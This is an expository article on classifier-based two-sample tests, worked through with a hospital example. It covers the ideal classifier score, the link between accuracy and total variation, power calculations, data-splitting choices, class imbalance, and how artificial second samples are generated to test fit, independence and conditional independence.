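# Classifier-based two-sample tests

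## What does a two-sample test ask, and what can a classifier contribute?

A classifier-based two-sample test is a statistical procedure for deciding whether two sets of data come from the same probability distribution. The analyst trains a classifier (a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new items into classes) to tell the two sets apart, then checks whether it does better than guessing on data not used in training. If both sets come from the same distribution, there is nothing for the classifier to learn, so it should do about as well as guessing on new data. The method dates from the early 2000s, but the question it addresses and most of its vocabulary are much older.

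### The two-sample problem

A hospital emergency department might record forty measurements for every patient, such as age, temperature, pulse and blood pressure. Its staff rely on a risk model fitted to last month's records, and they want to know whether they are still seeing the same sort of patients. The two months' records will differ because they come from different people, so the staff need to know whether the difference is larger than they would expect between two random draws from one unchanging population.

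Last month's records come from a distribution P and this month's from a distribution Q, and the hospital has only a finite sample from each. The null hypothesis is that P = Q, and a two-sample test is a rule that uses the two samples to decide whether to reject it. *Two-Sample Testing via Path-based Inference* (2026) writes the rule as a function that equals 0 or 1 and can depend on random numbers as well as on the data. The rule must allow for randomness here because training a classifier usually involves random choices, such as which records to train on.

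Similar questions come up wherever data arrive in batches. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the difficulty of comparing two versions of self-driving software on public roads. One version may have the better record only because it met easier traffic, so engineers can test whether the two sets of recorded driving scenarios share a distribution before they compare the scores. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (Stolte, Kappenberg and colleagues, 2023) mentions other uses, such as judging whether a predictive model will carry over to a new dataset and whether simulated data resemble real data.

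A two-sample test reduces the two samples to one number, the test statistic, which tends to be larger the more the samples differ. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a statistic at least as extreme as the one observed. The analyst fixes a level alpha in advance, often 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below it. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a type I error, and a test is valid at level alpha if the probability of this error is at most alpha. The test's power is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when it is false. A rule that never rejects is valid at every level but has zero power, so a test has to be judged on both validity and power. A test can have high power against one kind of difference and almost none against another.

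People routinely misread p-values. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found that even people with advanced statistical training make mistakes such as taking the p-value for the probability that the null hypothesis is true or assuming that a significant result must reflect a large difference.

Computing a p-value requires the distribution of the statistic under the null hypothesis, but that hypothesis specifies only that P = Q, not what P is. Exchangeability gets around this problem. Observations are exchangeable if reordering them does not change their joint distribution. If P = Q and the records are independent draws, the pooled records are exchangeable, so we can treat the month labels as if they had been assigned at random.

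Suppose the hospital had only two temperatures from last month, 36.8 and 37.0, and two from this month, 38.1 and 38.4. There are six ways to label two of the four patients "last month" and the other two "this month". Under the null hypothesis all six are equally likely, and only one gives this month both of the higher readings. The p-value for "this month's patients are hotter" is therefore 1/6, whatever the distribution of temperatures. Four patients can never produce a p-value below 0.05 with this method, but with five from each month there are 252 assignments and the smallest possible p-value is about 0.004. A permutation test applies this reasoning to larger samples by shuffling the labels many times, recomputing the statistic after each shuffle, and comparing the real value with the shuffled ones.

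### Why one variable at a time is not enough

Good tests already exist for comparing two samples of a single measurement. The Mann-Whitney test ranks the values from both samples together and checks whether one sample's values tend to rank higher. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the fraction of each sample at or below each value t, and its statistic is the largest gap between the two fractions. The tests are sensitive to different kinds of difference. If two symmetric distributions have the same centre but different spreads, their values rank equally high on average, so the Mann-Whitney test will mostly miss the difference, while the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test will find it given enough data.

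Both depend on numbers having an order, and records with forty measurements have no natural order. The hospital could run a separate test on each of the forty columns, but at a level of 0.05 it should expect an average of two false alarms in a month when nothing has changed. Guarding against those requires a stricter level for each column, which reduces power.

A more serious problem is that the samples can differ even when no single column does. For example, high temperatures may have gone with fast pulses last month but no longer do, while the distributions of temperature and pulse are each unchanged. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (Cai, Goggin and Jiang, 2019) describes a case with 100 normally distributed variables. Each variable had the same mean and variance in both samples, but the covariances between variables were 0.01 in one sample and 0.21 in the other. Testing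 one column at a time cannot detect such a difference, however much data there is.

Comparing the joint distributions directly is hard because there is too little data. Friedman pointed out in *On Multivariate Goodness-of-Fit and Two-Sample Testing* (2003) that extensions of the one-variable tests lose power rapidly as the number of variables grows, because any finite sample is sparse in a space of many dimensions. If each of the hospital's forty measurements is split into "high" and "low", there are 2^40 possible combinations, about a trillion, so ten thousand patients leave nearly all of them empty. Hotelling's generalisation of the t-test compares averages in many dimensions, but it cannot detect a change in spread or correlation alone.

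### The number an ideal classifier returns

A classifier can turn each forty-column record into a single number on which the two samples differ as much as possible, so one-variable tests work again.

A probabilistic classifier takes a record x and returns a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that x belongs to a particular class. For the two-sample problem, we pool the samples, label each record with the month it came from, and train the classifier to predict that label. An ideal classifier's score would be the exact probability, which we can calculate with Bayes' theorem.

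Write p(x) and q(x) for the densities of P and Q, which measure how common records like x are under each distribution, and suppose the pool contains equally many records from each month. Records near x then enter the pool from last month at a rate proportional to p(x)/2 and from this month at a rate proportional to q(x)/2. Given that a record is at x, therefore,

- the probability that it came from last month is p(x) / (p(x) + q(x));
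- the probability that it came from this month is q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

These add up to one, so either can be called the score. Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance*, use the expression with p in the numerator. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016), which gave the method its usual name, scores a point by the probability that it belongs to the second sample. From here on, "score" means that probability.

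Dividing top and bottom by q(x) puts the ideal score in terms of the density ratio r(x) = p(x)/q(x), which measures how much likelier a point is under P than under Q:

score(x) = 1 / (1 + r(x)).

The score is one half where a record is equally common in both months, one third where it was twice as common last month, and three quarters where it is three times as common this month. The score always decreases as the density ratio r rises, so sorting records by score puts them in the reverse order of sorting by r.

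If the samples differ in size, the formula needs a correction, and Cai and colleagues give the general version. When a fraction π of the pool comes from the first sample, the probability that a record at x came from there is πp(x) / (πp(x) + (1 − π)q(x)), and the odds are the density ratio times the known constant π/(1 − π). It is easy to forget this constant. If last month's sample had three times as many patients as the other, a classifier that always answers "last month" would be right 75% of the time without having learned anything. The general formula also lets us restate the null hypothesis, because P = Q exactly when the ideal score is the same for every record.

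The density ratio is the right thing to estimate because of the Neyman-Pearson lemma. If we knew p and q exactly and had only to decide which of them had produced a given sample, no test at the same level would have more power than the one that multiplies the density ratios of all the sample points and decides by the size of the product. Cai and colleagues use this as an upper bound on power for the two-sample problem. In practice p and q are unknown, and estimating either in forty dimensions is very hard, but a classifier's odds estimate their ratio without estimating the densities themselves. A real classifier may not reach this bound. Their proof that it does with unlimited data requires the estimated scores to converge to the ideal ones everywhere at once, a condition they concede is rather artificial.

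### How often the best classifier is right

Now let the classifier commit itself to an answer. With balanced samples the best rule is to answer "last month" wherever p(x) is larger than q(x), and "this month" elsewhere. Its accuracy, the probability of a correct answer, is half the integral of the larger of the two densities. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half their absolute difference, and each density integrates to one, so

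best accuracy = ½ + ½ · TV(P, Q),

where TV is the total variation distance, half the integral of |p − q|. Equivalently, TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that never overlap. *Mimic and Classify* (2018) labels this identity folklore, and it appears under several names. Lu and colleagues, for example, state it as total variation being twice the best classifier's advantage over chance.

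No classifier can be more accurate than the best possible one, so twice a classifier's accuracy minus one is a lower bound on the total variation distance, as Tao and colleagues point out. The bound applies to the classifier's long-run accuracy, but accuracy measured on a limited number of points can be higher than that by luck.

These numbers can be modest. For example, let P be a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let Q be the same with mean 0.5. In the hospital, this would be one measurement whose average has risen by half a standard deviation, which most clinicians would consider a noticeable change. The densities cross at 0.25, so the best rule assigns values above 0.25 to "this month". It is right with probability Φ(0.25) ≈ 0.599, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, and the total variation distance is about 0.197. Even a classifier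 with complete knowledge of both distributions is therefore wrong about two times in five. For a reading of 3, far out in the tail, the ideal score is still only about 0.80.

A test can still detect the shift because it pools many weak guesses. On 100 new points, a classifier no better than chance gets about 50 right, give or take 5, and the ideal one gets about 60. On 1,000 points, the first gets about 500, give or take 16, and the ideal one gets about 599, which is too many to attribute to luck. At level 0.05, an approximate formula from Lopez-Paz and Oquab puts the power of an accuracy-based test at roughly 22% with 20 new points, 63% with 100, and over 99% with 500.

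Real classifiers have to learn the boundary from data, which can make them much less accurate when there are many variables. *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing* (Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman, 2016) uses a formula for the error of Fisher's linear discriminant, which separates two normal samples with a flat boundary. If the same shift of 0.5 is in one of 100 independent variables and the classifier is trained on 100 points from each sample, the formula gives an accuracy of about 53%, while the ideal is still 60%. With 100 new points, the power drops from 63% to about 16%.

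A classifier with low accuracy can still give strong evidence that two distributions differ. Lu and colleagues tested one artificial dataset in which the distributions differed only in a small region. Their classifier was right 53.1% of the time, and the p-value was 0.012. In another dataset the distributions differed much more and accuracy was 64.9%, but the p-value was again 0.012. The p-value therefore does not measure how far apart the distributions are.

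A poor classifier reduces a test's power but does not by itself raise its type I error rate. *Conformal C2ST* (2025) bases its p-values on exchangeability and shows that they are valid for any scoring function, including that of a weak or overfitted classifier. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a related test, under conditions on how the analyst splits the data or on the stability of the training. This is a large part of the method's appeal, since an analyst can try a complex classifier that nobody fully understands and still control type I errors, provided the testing is done properly.

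The choice of classifier matters a good deal. Friedman observed that a sufficiently flexible learner will detect any difference given unlimited data, but warned that this has at best limited meaning for finite samples. He expected nearest-neighbour and kernel methods to do well when the samples differ on a large fraction of the variables, and decision trees when they differ on only a few.

### Where the method came from

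At a 2003 conference on statistical problems in particle physics, astrophysics and cosmology, the Stanford statistician Friedman proposed training a learner on the pooled samples and applying an ordinary one-variable test to its scores. He also noted that one can check data against a theoretical distribution by drawing an artificial second sample from the theory.

Statisticians had already estimated unknown densities by training a classifier to separate real observations from artificial noise. Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012), in *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics*, turned this into a general estimation method. They generate noise from a known density and fit a logistic regression to distinguish the data from it. The fit estimates the log of the ratio of the data density to the noise density, and adding the known log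 density of the noise gives an estimate of the log density of the data. The noise must cover every region where data occur, because the classifier can't estimate the ratio where there is no noise to compare with the data. Gutmann and Hyvärinen also advise making the noise resemble the data in some respect, since a classifier can separate very different noise without learning much about the data's structure. *Calibrating simplified vine copulas with a noise contrastive estimation approach* (2026) uses the method with modern classifiers in place of logistic regression, to correct simplified models of the dependence among many variables.

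Neuroscientists also use classifiers to test whether two distributions differ. In the 2008 study *Using fMRI Brain Activation to Identify Cognitive States*, researchers trained a classifier for each participant to tell, from four seconds of brain-scan data, which of two categories of object the person was looking at. They measured accuracy on separate data and compared it with the accuracy they got after shuffling the labels 1,000 times. This is a two-sample test, though the study didn't call it one, because accuracy above one half is evidence that the scans have different distributions under the two conditions. A 2025 study, *Replay in the human visual cortex during brief task pauses*, took the same approach with six classes, so it tested accuracy against a chance level of one in six.

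With this practice in mind, Ramdas and colleagues asked how much a two-sample test loses by relying on a classifier. Their worry came from the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's advice not to solve a harder general problem as a step toward an easier one. A trained classifier is much more elaborate than the yes-or-no answer a test needs. For normal distributions with equal covariances, they found that using a classifier reduces statistical efficiency by at most a constant factor, which may still matter when data are scarce.

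Lopez-Paz and Oquab combined these ideas later in 2016 and called the procedure the classifier two-sample test, or C2ST. Others now treat their version, which uses accuracy on held-out data as the statistic, as standard.

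## How is a classifier turned into a test, step by step?

Suppose the hospital has 1,000 patient records from last month and 1,000 from this month. The standard C2ST holds out some of these records while training the classifier, then counts how many of them the classifier assigns to the right month. Lopez-Paz and Oquab describe the procedure for two samples of equal size, and the steps for the hospital are as follows.

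1. Label every record from last month 0 and every record from this month 1.
2. Pool the 2,000 labelled records and shuffle them.
3. Split the pool into a training set and a held-out set, here of 1,000 records each.
4. Train a classifier on the training set, so that it can give any record a score.
5. Predict 1 for each held-out record that scores above one half, and 0 for the others. The test statistic is the accuracy, the fraction of held-out records whose predicted label is correct.
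6. Compute the p-value, which is the probability that random guessing would do at least this well, and reject the null hypothesis if it is below alpha.

The analyst may compare kinds of classifier and tune their settings freely within the training set, but should use the held-out set only once. An analyst who tried ten useless classifiers on the held-out set and kept the best would have about a 40% chance of getting a p-value below 0.05, if the ten accuracies were independent.

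Step 6 requires the distribution of the accuracy under the null hypothesis, where any prediction has probability ½ of being correct. If the held-out labels behave like independent tosses of a fair coin, the number of correct predictions among the n_te held-out records follows a Binomial(n_te, ½) distribution. For large n_te, the accuracy is approximately normal with mean ½ and variance 1/(4n_te).

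### 540 correct out of 1,000

Say the hospital's classifier gets 540 of the 1,000 held-out records right, an accuracy of 54%. Under the null hypothesis the standard deviation of the accuracy is √(1/4,000) ≈ 0.0158. The observed accuracy is 0.04 above one half, so

z = 0.04 / 0.0158 ≈ 2.53,

and the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 2.53 is about 0.006. The exact binomial calculation also gives 0.006. The hospital can therefore reject the null hypothesis at level 0.05, and at 0.01 too. With only 100 held-out records, the same 54% would give a p-value of about 0.24.

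At level 0.05, the cutoff is 1.645 standard deviations above one half, or 52.6%, which means at least 527 correct answers. The test is one-sided because only an accuracy above one half counts as evidence of a difference, so a classifier that got 460 right would have a p-value above 0.99. A two-sided test would raise the cutoff to about 53.1%, making real differences harder to detect.

### Friedman's version

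Friedman's 2003 procedure holds nothing back.

1. Pool the 2,000 records and label them by month.
2. Train a classifier on all of them.
3. Use that classifier to score the same 2,000 records.
4. Apply a one-variable test, such as Mann-Whitney or Kolmogorov-Smirnov, to the two sets of 1,000 scores, and keep its statistic.
5. Shuffle the labels among the records, train a new classifier from scratch, score all the records again and recompute the statistic. Repeat this many times.
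6. Reject the null hypothesis if the original statistic is at or above the 1 − alpha quantile of the shuffled ones.

Step 5 is necessary because the classifier was trained on the labels of the records it scores. Friedman notes that the published null distributions for one-variable tests apply only if the classifier scores data it was not trained on. Otherwise the two sets of scores will differ even when P = Q, because the classifier has fitted chance patterns in the sample. Retraining on shuffled labels gives each new classifier the same opportunity to fit chance patterns, so the comparison is fair.

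Friedman's version is fair, but it can be useless with the wrong classifier. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier gives each record the label of the most similar record in its training set. When it scores its own training data, every record's nearest neighbour is itself, so the two months' scores separate perfectly. The same happens after every shuffle, so the original statistic never stands out and the test has no power. Friedman's version therefore needs a classifier that cannot memorise its data, whereas in the standard test memorising shows up as poor accuracy on the held-out records.

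Retraining is also slow. If training takes one minute, 999 shuffles take almost 17 hours. Friedman's test is valid for any number of shuffles, but more shuffles increase its power until the gains level off. An analyst who splits the data can run a permutation test without retraining. In *AutoML Two-Sample Test*, Kübler, Stimper and colleagues (2022) train once, score each held-out record once, and then shuffle the stored scores.

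Ramdas and colleagues call Friedman's proposal fundamentally different from a test of held-out accuracy. The two differ in which records get a score and in what the analyst computes from the scores. These choices are separate, so an analyst can, for instance, apply the Mann-Whitney test to held-out scores and use its ordinary null distribution.

### The power of the standard test

Lopez-Paz and Oquab give an approximate formula for the standard test's power, the probability that it detects a real difference. The power figures quoted earlier for a shift of half a standard deviation come from this formula. Power depends on the number of held-out records, on alpha, and on ε, the amount by which the trained classifier's true accuracy on new records exceeds the chance level of ½.

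Write z_α for the 1 − alpha quantile of the standard normal distribution, which is 1.645 when alpha is 0.05. Under the null hypothesis the accuracy has standard deviation 1/(2√n_te), so the test rejects when the accuracy exceeds

½ + z_α / (2√n_te).

If P and Q differ, the accuracy is centred on ½ + ε instead. A single prediction is right with probability ½ + ε and wrong with probability ½ − ε, so its variance is the product of the two, ¼ − ε², and the variance of the accuracy is (¼ − ε²)/n_te. (Some patients are easier to place than others. Lopez-Paz and Oquab allow for this by treating the predictions as tosses of differently biased coins, and then approximate the total with a binomial distribution that uses the average bias.)

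The power is the probability that a normal variable with this centre and variance lands above the cutoff. The centre is ε − z_α/(2√n_te) above the cutoff. Dividing this distance by the standard deviation and multiplying top and bottom by √n_te gives

power ≈ Φ( (ε√n_te − z_α/2) / √(¼ − ε²) ),

where Φ is the same function as before.

The term z_α/2 means z_α divided by 2, where the factor of 1/2 is the standard deviation of a single fair coin toss. It is not the α/2 quantile used in two-sided tests, which many textbooks write almost identically.

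For a true accuracy of 54% (ε = 0.04), 1,000 held-out records and alpha = 0.05, the numbers are:

- ε√n_te = 0.04 × 31.62 = 1.265;
- z_α/2 = 0.822;
- √(¼ − ε²) = 0.498;
- power ≈ Φ(0.443 / 0.498) = Φ(0.89) ≈ 0.81.

Using the two-sided quantile, 1.96, instead of 0.822 would have given 8%. The exact binomial calculation gives 80%, so the approximation is good at this size. If the classifier's true accuracy is 54%, the test would still miss the difference in about one trial in five.

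The analyst can also use the formula to choose how many held-out records to collect. To reach 80% power at level 0.05, the test needs about 960 records if the classifier's true accuracy is 54%, about 3,900 if it is 52%, and about 15,500 if it is 51%. Halving ε quadruples the required number because ε is multiplied by √n_te in the formula.

However, the hospital doesn't know the true accuracy. The observed 54% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 51% to 57%. With 1,000 held-out records, the power would be 35% if the true accuracy were 52%, and 98% if it were 56%. Putting the observed accuracy into the formula afterwards therefore gives a poor estimate of the power the test had. The formula is more useful for planning a test.

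### How much data to hold out

With a fixed number of records, every record moved into the held-out set raises n_te but leaves less for training, which tends to lower ε. Lopez-Paz and Oquab relate this trade-off to the choice of classifier. A simple classifier misses some patterns but needs little training data, so more records can be held out, while a flexible one can find more patterns but needs a larger training set. In their experiments, a neural network with one hidden layer of 20 units did well, and they saw no significant improvement from making it larger.

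To see how much the split matters, we need a learning curve, meaning a rule for how ε grows with the number of training records m. The two curves used here are assumptions chosen for illustration and do not come from any experiment:

- flexible classifier: ε = 0.08 × m / (m + 1,000), which levels off at an accuracy of 58%;
- simple classifier: ε = 0.045 × m / (m + 125), which levels off at 54.5%.

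Both reach 54% with 1,000 training records. The power formula then gives these results for the hospital's 2,000 records at level 0.05:

| Training / held-out | Flexible: accuracy | Flexible: power | Simple: accuracy | Simple: power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 / 1,600 | 52.3% | 57% | 53.4% | 86% |
| 1,000 / 1,000 | 54.0% | 81% | 54.0% | 81% |
| 1,600 / 400 | 54.9% | 63% | 54.2% | 51% |

In each case, the largest training set gives the most accurate classifier but not the most powerful test, because 400 held-out records are too few to show reliably that its accuracy is above chance. Under these assumptions, the flexible classifier's test is most powerful with an equal split. The simple classifier's test is most powerful with about 540 training records, reaching a power of about 88%.

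Some theory favours an equal split. Ramdas and colleagues studied Fisher's linear discriminant on normal samples of equal size, with many variables and a small difference in means. They proved that when the covariance matrix is known, power is highest with half the data in the training set and half in the test set. In this setting the classifier is barely better than chance, and ε grows in proportion to the square root of the number of training records. So ε√n_te is proportional to the square root of the product of the two set sizes, which for a fixed total is largest when the sizes are equal. It is unknown whether this still holds when the covariance matrix has to be estimated.

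Experiments roughly agree. In *A Witness Two-Sample Test*, Kübler, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2021) used artificial data with 100 records per sample to try different splits for a related test, which compares the average score in the two samples instead of the accuracy. An equal split gave the highest power when they fixed the method's settings beforehand. When the training stage also had to choose among ten versions of the kernel (the function that measures how similar two records are), the best split put more than half of the data into training. They could not say how much more, so they recommend an equal split and describe the best ratio as an open problem. Stolte and colleagues, however, cite critics of accuracy-based tests who advise larger held-out sets.

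An equal split is a reasonable default, but the analyst should depart from it when there is a good reason, such as a classifier already known to learn quickly. The analyst must choose the split before seeing the held-out accuracies, because trying several splits and reporting the best one inflates the type I error rate, just as trying several classifiers does.

### Using every record for both purposes

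A single split wastes data because no record is used for both training and testing. Hediger, Michel and Näf (2019), in *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing*, avoid this by using a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. Each tree is trained on records drawn at random with replacement, which leaves out about a third of the data. They predict each record's label using only the trees that were not trained on it, so every record can be used for both training and testing.

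The predictions are no longer independent, though, because each record helps train the trees that predict the others. The binomial distribution therefore does not apply, so Hediger and colleagues shuffle the labels and refit the forest each time, as Friedman does. In one example, they drew 300 records from each of two five-variable normal distributions that differed only in the correlation between the last two variables (0 in one, 0.8 in the other). With 500 trees, the p-value was 0.0099, the smallest possible with 100 shuffles. They report that this version had substantially more power in simulations than the one with a held-out set.

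Cross-fitting does something similar for any classifier by dividing the data into folds and scoring each fold with a classifier trained on the others. With five folds, the hospital would train on 1,600 records at a time and still score all 2,000. According to *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference*, this larger training set should produce a better classifier than a single split would. But the scores again depend on one another, which makes the null distribution harder to work out.

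Álvarez-Ayllón, Palomo-Duarte and Dodero (2022), in *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps*, avoid the split by ignoring the labels during training. They fit a grid of cells to the pooled records so that similar records fall in the same or neighbouring cells, then use a chi-squared test to compare how many records from each sample land in each cell. On a catalogue of astronomical objects, where one sample contained only the brighter ones, their test missed the difference far less often than two standard C2STs did, even with small samples. They suggest that the split may be the reason, which is plausible, but the methods also differ in other ways. In another experiment, on normal samples with different covariances, their test and a neural-network C2ST needed more data than a nearest-neighbour C2ST, which also splits its data.

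### When one sample is much larger

So far the two samples have been the same size. Suppose instead that 900 of the 1,000 held-out records come from last month and 100 from this month. A classifier that always answers "last month" would then be right 90% of the time, so 50% is the wrong benchmark for accuracy.

The usual remedy is to compute the error rate separately for each sample and average the two. Hediger and colleagues show why this average is still ½ under the null hypothesis. If P = Q, the classifier labels the same fraction c of patients "this month" in both months. It is then wrong on a fraction c of last month's records and 1 − c of this month's, so the average is ½ for any c. A classifier that always gives the same answer has error rates of 0 and 1, which also average to ½, so it gains nothing from the imbalance.

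Zhou and Yu (2026), in *From Imbalance to Evidence*, write the standard test in this form. If e₀ and e₁ are the two error rates, measured on n₀ and n₁ held-out records, the statistic is

T = ( (e₀ + e₁)/2 − ½ ) / √( e₀(1 − e₀)/(4n₀) + e₁(1 − e₁)/(4n₁) ),

which is approximately standard normal under the null hypothesis when neither sample is much larger than the other. A large negative value is evidence of a difference. With 500 records from each month and both error rates at 46%, T is −2.54, close to the running example with its sign reversed. With 900 and 100 records and the same error rates, T is −1.52 and the p-value is about 0.06. The total number of records and the average accuracy have not changed, but the error rate on this month's patients now rests on only 100 of them, and the test no longer rejects at 0.05.

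Imbalance also affects training. Since most of the training records come from the larger sample, a classifier can get a low training error just by favouring that sample, and it may learn little about how the two differ. In simulations with very unequal samples, Zhou and Yu found that T no longer followed the normal distribution and that the test became too conservative. *LOTTERY* (2026) points out that adding records from the larger sample doesn't help with the smaller one. If this month has only 40 patients, an equal split leaves 20 for training and 20 for testing, however many records last month supplies.

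Zhou and Yu instead use the surplus by dividing the larger sample into blocks about the size of the smaller one. They train a separate classifier on each block together with the smaller sample's training records, and test all the classifiers on the same held-out records. They then combine the resulting p-values using a rule that accounts for their dependence. An enhanced version repeats the procedure with the training and held-out sets swapped, so that each record in the smaller sample is used once for training and once for testing. In their simulations with severe imbalance, these tests usually had more power than the alternatives they tried while controlling type I errors.

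## Where does the artificial or resampled data come from?

In the hospital example both samples are real, but the test runs the same way if the analyst creates one of them. The null hypothesis is still P = Q, but its meaning depends on how the analyst created that sample, so the same classifier and statistic can test quite different claims.

| Second sample | Null hypothesis | What the test assumes |
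|---|---|---|
| Draws from a reference model | The real data come from that model | The analyst fixed the model before seeing these data |
| Real pairs (x, y) with the y values shuffled | X and Y are independent | The pairs are independent draws |
| Real triples (x, y, z), with y taken from the record with the nearest z | X and Y are independent once Z is known | The distribution of Y changes smoothly with Z |
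| Real records from another population, reweighted | Y depends on X in the same way in both populations | The analyst can estimate the weights accurately |
| Real x values with y drawn from a model's predicted probabilities | The model's probabilities are correct | The analyst fitted the model on other data |

The last column is easy to neglect. A classifier picks up any difference between the samples, including one the analyst introduced by making the second sample badly, and the analyst cannot tell from the p-value which kind it is.

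### Draws from a reference model

If a theory gives a definite probability distribution for an experiment's measurements, a physicist can test the theory as Friedman suggested, by drawing the second sample from that distribution. Generating artificial records takes only computing time, so there can be more of them than real ones. The test is valid for any number of artificial records, and its power grows with that number but levels off once they greatly outnumber the real ones.

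Shuffling the labels gives the null distribution, as before. Friedman also proposes a method that takes more computation. It draws many new artificial samples and recomputes the statistic for each. As he describes it, each repeat compares the same real data with a new artificial sample. This doesn't work, because the original statistic comes from the same kind of comparison, so its rank among the repeats is random even if the theory is wrong. To fix this, each repeat must also replace the real data with a sample of the same size drawn from the theory. The repeats then show how large the statistic gets when the theory is true.

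The reference distribution has to be fixed in advance. If the physicist first tunes the theory's parameters to the measurements being tested, the artificial sample will resemble them more closely than it should, and the test will tend to miss real faults in the theory.

The same method can evaluate image generators. Lopez-Paz and Oquab applied it to generative adversarial networks, which are trained against a second network that tries to tell real images from generated ones. They compared generated pictures of bedrooms and faces with 10,000 real pictures held out from training. On raw pixels, the tests separated real from generated images almost perfectly for every generator, however good its pictures looked, because the generated images contained faint checkerboard patterns. Lopez-Paz and Oquab then passed all the images through a network trained on natural photographs and ran the tests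 on its output. This time the statistics differed between generators. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest using such rankings to choose between models. The null hypothesis was presumably false for all of these generators, so the useful information was in the size of the statistic, which depended on how the images were represented.

### Shuffled pairs

Suppose the hospital wants to know whether pulse and temperature are related. It keeps its real pairs (x_i, y_i) as one sample and makes the other by shuffling the temperatures among the patients, which gives pairs (x_i, y_σ(i)), where σ is a random reordering. Each column contains the same values in both samples, so a test on either variable alone cannot distinguish them. The shuffle removes only the relation between the columns, so if pulse and temperature are independent, the two samples have the same distribution.

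Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried this on a relation that ordinary correlation misses. They drew x from a standard normal distribution and set y = cos(δx) plus normal noise with standard deviation γ. The cosine is symmetric around zero, so x and y are uncorrelated although y depends strongly on x. Starting from 2,000 pairs with δ = 1 and γ = 0.25, they varied the sample size, the frequency δ and the noise γ in turn, with 100 trials for each setting. A C2ST with a small neural network needed the fewest pairs. A nearest-neighbour C2ST performed best at high frequencies, and the neural network tied for best with a kernel-based test when there was a lot of noise. Lopez-Paz and Oquab warn that tests designed specifically for independence may have more power than this general method.

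Cai, Lei and Roeder (2021), in *Asymptotic Distribution-Free Independence Test for High Dimension Data*, developed the idea into a test for records with thousands of columns. They split the records in half, and within each half they pair each X_i with the next record's Y, giving the last X the first Y. They train a neural network on the first half to separate real pairs from shifted ones. In the second half they compare every real pair with every shifted pair, and the statistic is the fraction of comparisons in which the shifted pair looks more real to the network. Under independence this is about one half, and a much smaller value is evidence of dependence. (A later section explains the advantages of statistics based on ranks.)

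The usual null distribution for such a statistic assumes two independent samples, but these samples are dependent because each shifted pair shares its X with one real pair and its Y with another. If the samples were independent, the statistic multiplied by the square root of the number of held-out records would have a variance of 1/6. Under the null hypothesis, the shared values make the two sets of scores rise and fall together, so the real variance is smaller. Cai, Lei and Roeder estimate two covariances, one for the shared X values and one for the shared Y values, and subtract both. The method fails if the network's ranking of a pair is the sum of a part that depends only on X and a part that depends only on Y, because shifting the Y values then leaves the total unchanged and the variance is zero. They argue that common classifiers do not rank pairs this way.

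They tested the method on 1,000 records in which X and Y had 100 variables each and only the first variable of X affected the first of Y. The test had the correct type I error and outperformed three established independence tests, although it used half the data for training and the others used all of it for testing. When the relation was Y₁ = a·log(4X₁²) plus noise, the other tests had very low power even with a strong signal. With a simple linear relation, the new test still worked when X and Y had 500 variables each, while distance correlation, the best of the other tests, lost power rapidly beyond 200. These settings favour a trained classifier, because the signal is in one pair of variables out of thousands and the network's training penalised the use of irrelevant variables. A linear classifier would do poorly here, because every variable has the same mean in both samples and only the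 relations between variables differ.

The real-data example used 11,188 blood cells. For each cell, biologists had measured the activity of 29,717 genes and the openness of 143,887 regions of the genome. Open regions allow genes to be read, so biologists already assumed that the two sets of measurements were related. The statistic was −80.95 standard deviations, so the p-value was practically zero. The test took about 14 minutes on ordinary processors, while the three rival tests ran out of memory at 16 gigabytes. The example mainly shows that the test can run at this scale, since nobody expected independence.

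### Borrowing from the nearest neighbour

Shuffling is the wrong way to generate data for testing whether two variables are independent given a third. Suppose age X affects how ill patients are, the severity of illness Z affects their length of stay Y, and age has no other effect on stay. Age and stay are then related, but they are independent given severity. Shuffling the stays among all patients would break the link between stay and severity as well as the link between stay and age. The classifier would detect that difference, and the test would wrongly reject conditional independence.

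The hospital therefore needs to exchange stays only between patients of equal severity. If severity is a continuous measurement, no two patients match exactly. Sen, Suresh and colleagues (2017), in *Model-Powered Conditional Independence Test*, use the closest match instead:

1. Divide the records at random into three equal groups.
2. Leave the first group as it is.
3. For each record (x, y, z) in the second group, find the record in the third group with the nearest z, and replace y with that record's y.
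4. Train a classifier to separate the first group from the altered second group, and measure its error on held-out records.

This works if similar severities have similar distributions of stay. Sen and colleagues state the requirement as smoothness conditions on the distribution of Y given Z and on the density of Z. Under these conditions, they bound the total variation distance between an altered record and one in which X and Y are independent given Z. The bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the size of each group and d is the number of variables in Z. Halving it takes twice as many records when Z has one variable, and about a thousand times as many when Z has ten. They report that the test does much better in practice than this worst case suggests.

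Because the matches are inexact, the classifier can do slightly better than chance even when X and Y are independent given Z. The borrowed y doesn't quite fit the record's z, while x and z still come from the same record. Sen and colleagues correct for this by training a second classifier on only y and z. Its advantage over chance estimates the bias. The test rejects conditional independence only if the full classifier's error is lower than the second classifier's by more than a chosen margin.

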